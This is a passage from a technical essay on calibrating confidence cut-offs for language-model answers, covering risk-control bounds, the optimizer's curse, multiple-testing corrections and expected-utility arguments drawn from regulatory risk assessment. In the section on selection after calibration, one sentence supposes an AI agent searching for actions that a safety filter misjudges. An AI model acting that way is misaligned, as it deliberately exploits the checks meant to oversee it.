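| LEC | 14.8% | 49.5% | 26% | 14.6% | 62.0% | 19% |
| A-CRC-QA | 14.3% | 46.2% | 13% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 8% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound, 95% | 12.4% | 39.1% | 3% | 11.8% | 51.4% | 2% |
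| Hoeffding bound, 95% | 11.0% | 33.3% | 1% | 10.3% | 44.9% | 0% |

On these figures, the share of questions answered is about 10 percentage points lower with the exact bound than with LEC, and the limit is exceeded about a tenth as often. Choosing the cut-off from observed frequencies leads to exceeding the limit on most splits, because this rule selects whichever permissive cut-off looks good enough on the calibration set.

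With a larger calibration set, the asymptotic method accepted a larger share of answers and exceeded the limit in fewer splits. As the set grew from 100 to 1,500 answers, the acceptance rate on CoQA rose from 31% to 48%, and the share of splits over the limit fell from 26% to 12%. On MedMCQA, the acceptance rate rose from 42% to 60%, and the share of splits over the limit fell from 20% to 8%.

These violation rates may be unreliable, because some of them are inconsistent. One test removes A-CRC-QA's requirement that stricter cut-offs also pass. The resulting rule is almost exactly LEC's, with a correction of about 0.85 of an error instead of one, but it exceeded the limit on 65% of CoQA splits, compared with 26% for LEC. Also, with 1,500 calibration answers, the reported error rate on CoQA has a mean of 14.5% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If its distribution is roughly bell-shaped,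 about 35% of splits should be above 15%, but the reported figure is 12%.

Another problem is that the method, as printed, requires the corrected condition to hold for the highest-scored answers on their own. At a 15% limit, this can happen only if at least six answers tie for the top score and all of them are correct. Otherwise the system would answer nothing, so the experiments either had many tied scores or used a somewhat different rule.

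The ordering of the rules is more believable than the percentages because it follows from the definitions. A rule whose average error rate equals the limit should exceed the limit on roughly half of all calibration sets. A rule that uses a 95% bound should exceed it on at most 5% of them, apart from chance variation in the test questions.

### Why the average guarantee fails

LEC's guarantee is wrong as stated. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the rule exceeds its average limit. Three of the paper's authors also co-wrote LEC.

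Suppose 6% of a model's answers are wrong at every confidence score. Then 6% of accepted answers will be wrong whichever ones the system accepts, so with a 5% limit it should never answer. But LEC lets it answer whenever the 20 highest-scored calibration answers are all correct, which happens 29% of the time. The error rate among accepted answers is then 6%, even averaged over all possible calibration sets.

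In this situation, any rule that accepts some answers will have an accepted-error rate of 6%, however it sets the cut-off. An average guarantee of this form therefore requires some further knowledge about the model.

The high-probability guarantee still holds because it allows for a small share of bad calibration sets. A 95% Clopper–Pearson bound meets a 5% limit only after at least 59 straight correct answers, which happens 2.6% of the time. A valid search over cut-offs keeps the total chance of wrongly answering at or below 5%.

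The proof for LEC treats the new question as interchangeable with the calibration questions after the cut-off has been chosen from the calibration questions alone. That step would be harmless if a stricter cut-off always lowered the quantity being limited, which is the number of accepted errors minus α times the number of accepted answers. But a stricter cut-off can raise this quantity, because refusing a correct answer adds α to it, while refusing a wrong one subtracts 1 − α.

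Wang and colleagues restore the guarantee by starting from a cut-off known to be safe by some margin and relaxing it by a limited number of steps. If the margin comes from data, they certify it on a separate sample, which brings back a failure probability δ. On three sets of questions, the method allowed more questions to be answered than the starting cut-off did, but the gain was small where the margin was small.

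Margins must be small when the limit on the error rate is strict. Suppose the limit is 1% and a known safe cut-off accepts 10% of questions with an error rate of 0.5%. With 10,000 calibration answers, the more direct of their two certificates doesn't allow the cut-off to be relaxed. With 100,000, it allows the cut-off to move past at most 36 more calibration answers.

### When no cut-off can pass

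Sometimes no rule yields an acceptable cut-off, so the system refuses every question. At a 5% limit, this happened with both LEC and the exact bound for Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA. At the same limit, A-CRC-QA yielded no acceptable cut-off on 16% of CoQA splits and 22% of MedMCQA splits.

A conservative method may fail to certify an error limit because it has too little calibration data, which more labels will solve. It may also fail because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and 90% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only accept all of the answers or none. Accepting all of them gives a 10% error rate, so a 5% limit can't be certified however much calibration data is added.

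Models that state their confidence in words or numbers come close to this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three open models on mathematics problems. Each model gave most of its answers one of a few high confidence values, whether the answers were right or wrong, and gave fewer than 5% of its answers a value below 0.5. With such scores, a system that answers only above a certified cut-off has very few cut-offs to choose from.

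Training that rewards accurate confidence did not solve this. It lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error, but the model still tended to give right and wrong answers similar confidence scores. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model rarely produced low confidence values during training, so it had few chances to learn from them.

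Their remedy is an extra stage of training on examples with evenly spread confidence values. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With this stage, confidence separated right from wrong answers better under all five training methods they tried, and accuracy stayed similar. Better scores reduce what is lost to caution by making more cut-offs worth certifying, which a better bound cannot do.

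The same effect appears with other kinds of score. In the CoQA tests, switching to a better measure of uncertainty raised A-CRC-QA's acceptance rate by about 4 percentage points.

### Error limits of 5% to 20%

The language-model results above all use error limits between 5% and 25%, and Park and colleagues' image system was allowed to be wrong nearly a quarter of the time. An action threshold of 0.99 corresponds to an error limit of 1%, where the gap between an average rule and a high-probability bound is much wider. The table shows how many errors each rule permits among 1,000 accepted calibration answers.

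| Limit on the accepted-error rate | LEC | 95% Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199 | 178 |
| 5% | 49 | 38 |
| 1% | 9 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0 | Cannot pass |

At a 20% limit, the bound permits about a tenth fewer errors than LEC, a requirement most models can still meet. At 1%, it permits fewer than half as many errors as LEC, and at 0.1% there are too few examples to satisfy the bound even with no errors. A loss of 6 percentage points of correct answers at a 5% limit is therefore a poor guide to the loss at 1%.

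Acceptance rates also fall quickly as the limit tightens. On CoQA, A-CRC-QA answered 79% of questions at a 25% limit, 46% at 15% and 12% at 5%. Most of these models are small. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they may keep high acceptance rates at stricter limits.

Testing such limits would also require better labels. The COIN and LEC experiments counted a free-form answer as correct if a program judged it similar enough to the reference answer, with a cut-off of 0.7 in one and 0.6 in the other. The CoQA tests accepted partial overlap in wording. A marking program that misjudges 2% of answers adds a modest error when the limit is 15%, but when the limit is 1%, the program's mistakes can outnumber the model's.

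## What happens to an estimate when only the highest ones are acted on?

Suppose an engineer has 20 score groups, each with a true probability of 0.97 and 50 calibration cases. The observed frequencies are right on average, but each group has a 22% chance of having no failures in its 50 cases. About four of the 20 groups will therefore have an observed frequency of 1.00, and the rest will average about 0.96. With the plug-in rule and an action threshold of 0.99, the engineer acts only on the groups with no failures, since a single failure lowers the frequency to 0.98. Every estimate acted on is 0.03 too high, and with G = 1 and L = 99 each action loses 2 on average.

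Selecting only the highest estimates biases them upward. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the errors average zero over all the groups. Above a high threshold the average error is positive, because a lucky record helps a group to get there. Adding groups doesn't remove this bias, since 2,000 of them would produce about 436 misleading records. Adding cases to each group reduces it, since a group with a true frequency of 0.97 and 500 cases reaches an observed frequency of 0.99 only about 0.25% of the time.

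### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 20 such options, the expected shortfall is about 1.87.

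The effect is weaker when one option is clearly the best, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that an error in their simulation had understated the disappointment, which fades more slowly than they first thought. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

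*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same bias, points out that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest one can still be the best bet, even though its estimated value is wrong. This does not hold for a fixed action threshold, because the engineer compares each estimate with 0.99 rather than with the other estimates. An error of 0.03 can then turn a correct refusal into a harmful action.

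### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls it towards what was plausible before the data came in. With a Beta(a, b) prior and s successes in n cases, the posterior mean is

(a + s)/(a + b + n).

A Beta(97, 3) prior has a mean of 0.97 and carries as much weight as 100 earlier cases with three failures. After 50 successes in 50 cases, the estimate rises to 147/150 = 0.98, only a third of the way from 0.97 to 1.00, because the new cases make up a third of the 150. At a threshold of 0.99, the system therefore acts on none of the 20 groups.

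A lower bound leads to the same refusal. A perfect group considered alone has a 95% lower bound of 0.942. If the engineer wants 95% confidence that all 20 groups' bounds hold at once, she divides δ by 20, and the bound falls to 0.887 even though the group's own record is the same.

| Number computed for a perfect group | Value after 50 cases | Perfect cases needed to act at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
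| Observed frequency | 1.000 | 1 |
| Posterior mean, Beta(97, 3) prior | 0.980 | 200 |
| 95% lower bound, one group | 0.942 | 299 |
| 95% lower bound, corrected for 20 groups | 0.887 | 597 |

Defenders of point estimates can reply that a posterior mean from a correct prior needs no correction for selection. Suppose the groups' true probabilities really do vary as Beta(97, 3) describes. Then 29% of groups will have a perfect record, and the average true probability among those groups is exactly 0.98. The posterior mean is, by definition, the average true probability of all the groups that would produce the same record. If m(D) is the posterior mean after record D, and the system acts whenever D belongs to some set of records A, then

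E[p | D in A] = E[m(D) | D in A].

The equation holds for any A, however strict, because the estimate is already right on average for each record in A. It also holds no matter how many other groups the engineer tests.

### When the prior is wrong

The reply depends on the prior matching how the groups really vary. In the opening example the match isn't exact, because every group is at exactly 0.97, so the estimate of 0.98 is 0.01 too high. This error is harmless because 0.98 is still below the threshold. The Jeffreys prior does much worse, because with it the system acts after 49 straight successes, and so acts on the same four groups as it would with the observed frequency.

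Getting the prior's mean right is not enough either. A prior with a mean of 0.97 and a weight of 25 or fewer earlier cases also puts a group with a perfect record at 0.99 or above. A prior this weak implies that the groups differ widely, with many nearly perfect and a few much worse. Acting on the perfect records is correct if the groups do differ that way, but it loses 2 each time if they are all at 0.97.

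The 20 groups' records give some evidence of how much the groups differ. The 2007 paper behind *The optimizer's curse* discusses hierarchical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the options being compared. If every group is at 0.97, about four of the 20 should have perfect records. If the groups vary as much as a prior worth ten cases implies, 11 or 12 should. An engineer could usually tell these situations apart. But Beta(97, 3) implies about six perfect records, and 20 groups are too few to reliably distinguish six from four.

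The damage from a wrong prior grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the engineer uses the Beta(97, 3) prior, collects 200 cases per group, and every group is really at 0.97. About one group in 440 will have a perfect record and an estimate of 0.99. The chance of acting on at least one group is about 4% with 20 groups and about 90% with 1,000, and every such action is a mistake. The corrected bound keeps that chance at or below 5% for any number of groups, but with 1,000 groups it requires a perfect record on 986 cases per group. A prior can therefore fit typical groups well and still give wrong estimates for the few that the system selects, because those estimates depend on the prior's assumptions about the very best groups.

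### Searching for a cut-off

Choosing the most permissive score cut-off that meets an error limit is also a form of selection, and the chosen cut-off tends to look safer than it is. In the CoQA and MedMCQA tests, when cut-offs were chosen this way by observed frequency, the error rate exceeded the limit on about two thirds of splits.

Computing a separate confidence bound for each cut-off reduces the problem but does not remove it. Different calibration sets give wrong bounds at different cut-offs, and one wrong bound at a permissive cut-off is enough to lead to a bad choice of cut-off. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 20 or more cut-offs the chance that at least one is wrong could in principle reach 100%. In practice it is far smaller, because neighbouring cut-offs accept mostly the same cases and their bounds tend to be wrong together.

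Sesia and Svetnik (2025) measured this effect in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*. They wanted to select lung-cancer patients with at most a 10% risk of an adverse event within a few months, and they simulated outcomes for 7,000 real patient records so that they would know the true risks. They used 1,000 calibration patients and 200 candidate cut-offs, and allowed a 10% chance of choosing an unsafe cut-off. Bounding the risk separately at each cut-off led to an unsafe choice up to about 19% of the time. Two methods that account for the search across cut-offs stayed within 10%.

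In *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate bounds to decide when a model should assert that one object in a photograph is to the left or right of another. They state that their search has no overall guarantee. With a 10% error limit and δ = 10%, between 76% and 86% of test splits met the limit, even counting splits where the model asserted nothing. Some of the shortfall from 90% is probably due to chance, because many test splits had fewer than 100 asserted claims.

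### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction is the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among the cut-offs as Park and colleagues divide it among bins. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced the testing procedure that Messoudi and Mansar used. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a valid correction, all the approved cut-offs are safe at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer can then pick any of them, even using the same calibration data to choose.

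Testing the cut-offs in an order set in advance avoids dividing δ among them, but one unlucky result can end the search early. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide δ by the number of starts rather than the number of cut-offs. Sesia and Svetnik use two starting points. Their fixed-order method usually selected more patients than bounds that hold for every cut-off at once, but it selected fewer when calibration data were scarce.

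*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) proposes another way to avoid stopping too early, which is to keep testing until more than η tests have failed. The procedure can then select an unsafe cut-off only if at least one of the first η + 1 unsafe cut-offs passes its test, so dividing δ by η + 1 is enough. For example, tolerating two failures means dividing δ by three, however many cut-offs there are.

The starting point matters most when calibration sets are small. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested rules for accepting language models' answers to school mathematics problems, using seven models and 67 to 158 calibration problems for each. The error limit was three quarters of each model's overall error rate, and δ was 10%. With the union bound over at most 20 cut-offs, the system approved a cut-off for 10% of calibration sets and accepted 5% of answers on average. Testing cut-offs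 in a fixed order raised these figures to 28% and 16%. The order typically began at a cut-off expected to accept about three times as many cases as are needed to pass with no errors, which left room for a few errors. Using the union bound with only five cut-offs raised the acceptance rate to just 7%.

An auditor who wants to prove the opposite, that no cut-off works, does not need to correct for testing several rules. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, imagine a vendor who claims that some rule on an agreed list accepts 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors. The auditor rejects the claim only if every rule fails its own test. If the claim is true, at least one rule meets it, so the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if that rule's test gives the wrong result.

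A long list still makes the audit more expensive. The rule that looks best on the audit data has benefited from luck, and it can look acceptable until the sample is large. If the rules are unions of up to K score intervals, the required sample is roughly proportional to

K(1 − κ)/(κγ²),

where κ is the acceptance rate that the vendor promises and γ is the margin by which the rules miss the error limit. In a simulation with K = 4, the list's cost was 4.4 times smaller at κ = 0.9 than at κ = 0.5. A vendor who must accept nearly everything has little freedom to leave out the cases that happened to go wrong.

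### What the full correction cost in one experiment

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compares separate bounds with a full correction. In the system it studies, one language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's confidence is below a first cut-off, it searches the web and judges again. If its confidence is then below a second cut-off, it abstains. Among the pairs of cut-offs whose own 95% Clopper–Pearson bound met the limit, the researchers chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts.

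With 1,000 calibration questions, there are up to a million pairs of cut-offs. Dividing δ = 0.05 by a million raises the number of error-free verdicts needed for a 10% limit from 29 to 160. A 1% limit would require 1,673, more than the whole calibration set. The table shows the percentage of verdicts the system accepted with separate bounds and with the correction, when Qwen3-8B both answered and judged.

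| Error limit | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 → 1 | 87 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| 15% | 91 → 64 | 100 → 93 | 24 → 0 | 49 → 0 |
| 20% | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 82 → 5 | 74 → 30 |
| 25% | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 80 | 96 → 72 |

On the two easier sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, the correction removed almost every verdict at a limit of 10%. Badshah and colleagues describe the correction as having almost no downside on these sets, which is true at limits of 20% and above.

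They left the correction out of their main experiments because the uncorrected search already controlled errors well in practice. They also say the union bound is very loose here, since neighbouring pairs of cut-offs accept almost the same verdicts, and they expect a sharper correction to be far less conservative. Their point about the union bound is sound, but the evidence that the uncorrected search controlled errors is weaker than it looks. They report average error rates over 100 splits, while the guarantee concerns how many calibration sets lead to error rates above the limit. On TriviaQA with a 15% limit, the average was 14%. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 2 points, as they report in general, then between 16% and 31% of splits would have been over the limit. Part of that spread comes from chance in the test questions, so these figures are not enough to determine whether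 at most 5% of calibration sets exceeded the limit, as guaranteed.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using one part of the calibration data to plan the tests and another to carry them out, which is also valid and requires fewer error-free verdicts. Badshah and colleagues could have chosen a pair of cut-offs on 500 questions and tested only that pair on the other 500, at the full δ. A 10% limit would then again require only 29 error-free verdicts.

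### Acting only when a bound passes

Even a fully corrected bound can be wrong much more often than δ among approved cut-offs, just as an ordinary bound can among a company's best-scoring models. This is because δ limits the error rate across all calibration sets, including those for which the system approves nothing and so cannot go wrong. Balaji proves that if a procedure approves a cut-off with probability P, the probability that an approved cut-off is unsafe can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 10% and approvals for 20% of calibration sets, half of the approved cut-offs could be unsafe.

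In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 calibration cases and a limit of half the model's error rate, the corrected Clopper–Pearson rule approved a cut-off for only 0.4% of calibration sets, but 69% of those approvals were wrong. The overall failure rate was still below 0.3%, well under the permitted 10%. Most of the wrong approvals in these simulations exceeded the limit only slightly, typically by 4% to 12% of the limit. With better scores and a looser limit, the rule approved a cut-off for 56% of calibration sets, and only 0.3% of those approvals were wrong.

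Selection can also happen after calibration. Balaji had two models write 32 answers to each problem and kept the answer with the highest score, using a cut-off calibrated on single answers. For one combination of model and score, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit, though for another it stayed at about 0.7 times the limit. An AI agent that searches for actions a safety filter misjudges would be selecting for the filter's errors deliberately. Calibrating the cut-off on best-of-32 answers restores the guarantee, but the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main combinations of model and score.

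## Does a decision-maker who maximises expected utility need a lower bound?

Someone who maximizes expected utility gives each possible outcome a value, weights the values by their probabilities and picks the action with the highest total. For a single choice between acting and abstaining, the only probability she needs is the average of those she considers possible. Arguments for a lower bound apply when people want something other than a good average outcome, or when many decisions depend on one estimate.

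### Treating a calibrated forecast as true

Suppose a model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that 99.2% of cases with a forecast of 0.992 turn out well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the classical result that, with such forecasts, no policy based only on the forecast has a higher expected utility than acting as if the forecast were the true probability.

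A policy that uses only the forecast must treat all cases at 0.992 alike, and the average result of any action on those cases equals the expected result calculated from the forecast. The action with the highest expected utility at 0.992 is therefore the best one for that group, and the same holds for every other forecast. With G = 1 and L = 99, an engineer who lowers 0.992 to 0.985 to be safe, and so does not act, forgoes an average gain of 0.2 per case.

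The converse also holds. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes forecasts as calibrated if and only if a decision-maker who follows them has no swap regret in any decision problem. Swap regret is how much the decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as abstaining whenever the forecast favoured acting.

However, calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a model that predicts the overall average for every case is calibrated. The theorem also assumes exact calibration.

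### Why only the average matters for one choice

A Bayesian handles the missing knowledge by averaging over it. The expected gain from acting is a straight line in p, so averaging the gain over all the values that p might have gives the gain at the average value:

E[pG − (1 − p)L] = E[p]G − (1 − E[p])L.

Suppose one score group is known to have a calibrated probability of 0.992. A second group's probability has a 90% chance of being 0.999 and a 10% chance of being 0.929, so its mean is also 0.992. Acting once on either group has an expected gain of 0.2. But the 95% lower credible bound for the second group is 0.929, so the lower-bound rule rules out acting on that group.

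*The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1986 article on how US agencies regulate cancer risks, gives a similar example. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. B is the safer choice, because its annual cancer risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. A cautious person may prefer A because its risk is known, but aversion to risk does not justify that preference, because both chemicals lead to the same two outcomes, cancer or no cancer, and only their probabilities differ.

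The argument also holds when the stakes grow with confidence. At any given speed, the car's expected outcome is still linear in p, so the best speed depends only on the posterior mean. A correct posterior mean doesn't need to be lowered, even though overestimating p near one does more harm than underestimating it.

None of this justifies using the observed frequency as the estimate. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, scientists think a risk is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability. The expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, which is nearly twice the most likely value but a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000. The three estimates fall in the same order after 50 successes in 50 cases. The most likely failure rate is zero, the mean under a uniform prior is 1.9%, and the 95% upper bound is 5.8%.

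### Counting caution twice

An action threshold of 0.99 already accounts for the 99-to-1 ratio of loss to gain, so a decision-maker who also requires a 95% lower bound acts as if the ratio were higher. For the worst record that the lower-bound rule would accept at t = 0.99, the table shows the ratio at which the Laplace estimate would only just justify acting.

| Calibration cases | Most failures accepted | Laplace estimate | Implied ratio of loss to gain |
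|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.9967 | 300 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.9950 | 199 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.9916 | 118 to 1 |

A mistake does the same harm in every row, yet the implied ratio falls from 300 to 118 as the calibration set grows. Someone who thinks one mistake does as much harm as 300 successes do good should raise the threshold to 0.9967 and keep it there, however much data she has.

Nichols and Zeckhauser make the same point about the fear of cancer. If people dread dying of cancer more than dying of a heart attack, regulators can give cancer deaths more weight, but they should not overstate how many there will be. Likewise, a school board that cares most about poor students would value their progress in reading more highly, without exaggerating how well a reading programme works for them.

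### How cautious estimates distort priorities

In the 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency looked for a "plausible upper bound" on each cancer risk instead of a best estimate. Its analysts estimated how much of a substance factories released, how much of it reached people and how much cancer each dose caused, making cautious assumptions at every step.

Nichols and Zeckhauser object first that conservative estimates compound. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an analyst uses twice the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Lower bounds compound in the same way. Suppose a system works only if five independent components all work, and each has passed 50 tests out of 50. The five Laplace estimates multiply to 0.91, and the five 95% lower bounds multiply to 0.74.

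Their more serious objection is that the amount of exaggeration varies from one risk to the next. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators restrict B because of these estimates and people switch to A, more people will get cancer.

Lower bounds penalize small samples, so they can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an operator can hand over only one of two kinds of request to a model. The model got all 200 test requests of the first kind right, and 9,880 out of 10,000 of the second. The first kind has the higher Laplace estimate (0.995 against 0.988), but the second has the higher 95% lower bound (0.986 against 0.985).

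Nichols and Zeckhauser's real case is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. The agency expected the cut to bring 150,000 children below a potentially hazardous blood lead level, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics warned that petrol with less lead would contain more benzene, which causes cancer. Analysts estimated the benzene risk from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, then extended the estimate in a straight line to levels more than 1,000 times lower. The lead estimate covered only harms observed near everyday levels, and for adults it included only white men aged 40 to 59. The EPA went ahead, partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was below four cancers a year from service stations. A larger exaggeration might have blocked a rule whose benefits were at least three times its costs.

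### Replies from the defenders of caution

The best-known reply came from Adam Finkel, a risk analyst. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, he concedes the point about rankings, which he calls the "fundamental logical flaw" of conservatism. But he argues that best estimates contain value judgements too, because choosing one means taking a view on how bad it is to err in each direction.

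Finkel returned to the subject in 1994, when a committee of the US National Academies could not agree and published two opposing appendices. In his, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, he argued that the EPA should start from the most cautious assumption that scientists find plausible and drop it only when there was persuasive evidence against it. He accepted that analysts could produce separate central estimates for ranking risks.

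His strongest argument is that when a risk is uncertain by orders of magnitude, a small chance of a very high value pulls the mean far above the median. If the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median, not far below the 90th percentile, which is 19 times the median. If it is a factor of 25, the mean almost equals the 95th percentile. An upper bound is then close to the number that a maximizer of expected utility should use, and multiplying several such bounds need not exaggerate the result.

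Finkel's argument is correct but weaker for calibration sets, where there is less uncertainty. After 50 successes in 50 cases, the mean failure rate of 1.9% is at the 63rd percentile of the posterior, far below the 95th. His argument would be stronger if the operator also suspected that new cases might fail ten times as often as the calibration cases.

Two of his other examples support point estimates better than he suggests. In one, a traveller leaves early for the airport because missing the plane is worse than waiting. She is choosing a departure time, not estimating a journey time. If each minute late is 19 times as bad as each minute early, she minimises her expected loss by allowing for the 95th percentile of the journey time. This safety margin follows from the relative losses, as the threshold of 0.99 does, so adding a second margin would make her wait longer than she thinks worthwhile.

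The other example is a baseball player who has one hit in his first 20 attempts and refuses a pay cut, because he has always hit about one in three. Finkel uses it to defend upper confidence limits when data are scarce. But the player appeals to his earlier record, and a posterior mean can combine that record with the 20 new attempts.

The opposing appendix, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepts cautious defaults where evidence is missing. It mainly objects that whoever picks the assumptions behind a single cautious number ends up making the policy. It argues that analysts should instead report the range of possible risks and how likely each is, and that officials should decide how cautious to be. Finkel, on the other side, had also called for analysts to report the full uncertainty.

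Later experts tended to favour using the mean. The National Academies' 2013 *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty* concludes that basing decisions on the tail of a distribution instead of its mean will typically misallocate resources. But it says the extent of compounding in practice is unclear, and cites research that found the effect dramatic in some cases and slight in others.

### What a system cannot learn by refusing

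Caution has another drawback when outcomes become known only after someone acts. A system that doesn't act on a score group because the group has too few cases never collects the cases that would change its decision.

Suppose a new score group is equally likely to have a success rate of 0.999 or 0.98, and 10,000 cases will arrive. The mean is 0.9895, so acting loses 0.05 per case on average, and neither the plug-in rule nor the lower-bound rule permits it. An operator could still act on the first 200 cases, for an expected loss of 10, and continue only if at most one fails. She would continue 98% of the time if the success rate is 0.999 and 9% of the time if it is 0.98. Her expected gain over all 10,000 cases is about 3,900, compared with zero if she never acts.

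Here, uncertainty about the probability is a reason to act, because the group's true probability may be much higher than 0.9895. If it were known to be 0.9895, the group would not be worth trying. The calculation assumes that L = 99 covers the full harm of each failure, and the operator should expect about two failures during the trial.

When outcomes appear only after acting, estimates that are too high also tend to correct themselves, because the system acts on the group and the failures show up. Estimates that are too low can persist. For example, if a group with a true success rate of 0.999 has one failure in its first 120 cases, its Laplace estimate is 0.984. The plug-in rule then stops acting on the group, so no later success can raise the estimate. A lower bound makes this more common because it refuses more groups.

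Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from approving a bad drug compared with the harm from withholding a good one, partly to avoid blame. Yet a drug's risks often become known only after it is on the market.

Cautious defaults can slow learning even where research can be done without acting first. Finkel's opponents feared that his demanding test for replacing a default would discourage research and keep the estimates from changing. Measurements in rats and then in monkeys had lowered the upper bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde at one part per million from 1.6% to 0.28% and then to 0.033%.

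Abstaining doesn't reduce learning if it also reveals the outcome. The slow car still detects whether the road was clear, and a reviewer who takes over a refused case labels it. But if a filter blocks a message and nobody reviews it, the operator never learns whether it was harmless. Reviewing or letting through a small random share of the refused cases would supply the missing labels.

### Guaranteeing a result instead of an average

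Some decision-makers want assurance about what they will actually get, and accept a lower average in return. In their February 2025 paper, Kiyani and colleagues ask what such people need from a model. A policy chooses an action a(x) for each case x and attaches a certificate ν(x), a promised minimum utility. The promise must hold with probability at least 1 − α:

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible subject to this condition. For a single case, the best certificate is a quantile of the utility, known in finance as value at risk.

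The researchers link this aim to prediction sets. A prediction set C(x) is a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over cases. The max–min rule picks the action whose worst result across the outcomes in the set is best. If the decision-maker knows only the sets and α is below one half, no other policy has a better worst case over all the data distributions that satisfy the 1 − α guarantee.

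Their main theorem is that a decision-maker given well-chosen sets can do as well as one who knows the full distribution. For the best possible policy and its certificates, let C(x) be the set of all outcomes in which the chosen action yields at least ν(x). The certificate holds with probability 1 − α, so the set contains the true outcome at least that often. The max–min rule on these sets then guarantees at least as much as the original policy did. Conversely, any valid sets give valid certificates, so neither approach can do better than the other.

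In practice, nobody knows the distribution, so Kiyani and colleagues propose a procedure called risk-averse calibration. It uses the model's probabilities to estimate how much utility could be guaranteed in each case at each level of certainty. It then divides the permitted errors among the cases using a single adjustable number, chosen on the calibration set so that the prediction sets contain the true outcome often enough. If the model's probabilities are poor, the certified utility is lower, but the guarantee still holds. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the procedure gave higher utility than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety.

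*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the theorem to cases where the action affects the outcome, as when a doctor picks a treatment. The prediction sets then have to cover the outcome of the action the rule picks.

A quantile guarantee can be less cautious than expected utility. This happens for the car with fixed stakes when the guarantee applies to each image separately. Speeding up yields 1 with probability c and −99 otherwise, so its guaranteed utility is 1 whenever c is at least 1 − α. At α = 0.05, the car speeds up at c = 0.96, even though the expected utility of doing so is −3. It would also speed up if a crash had a utility of −1,000,000, because the quantile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are.

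The averaged guarantee can permit even more. The best policy under it accepts the most probable cases first, until the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong reaches α. In the earlier example of 900 cases at 0.999 and 100 at 0.95, accepting every case brings that share to only 0.59%. With α = 1%, the policy therefore acts on all of them, including the 100 on which it loses 4 each. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* objects more broadly that the max–min rule may not match what users need, and that a set doesn't show them how likely each of its members is.

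### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain probabilities

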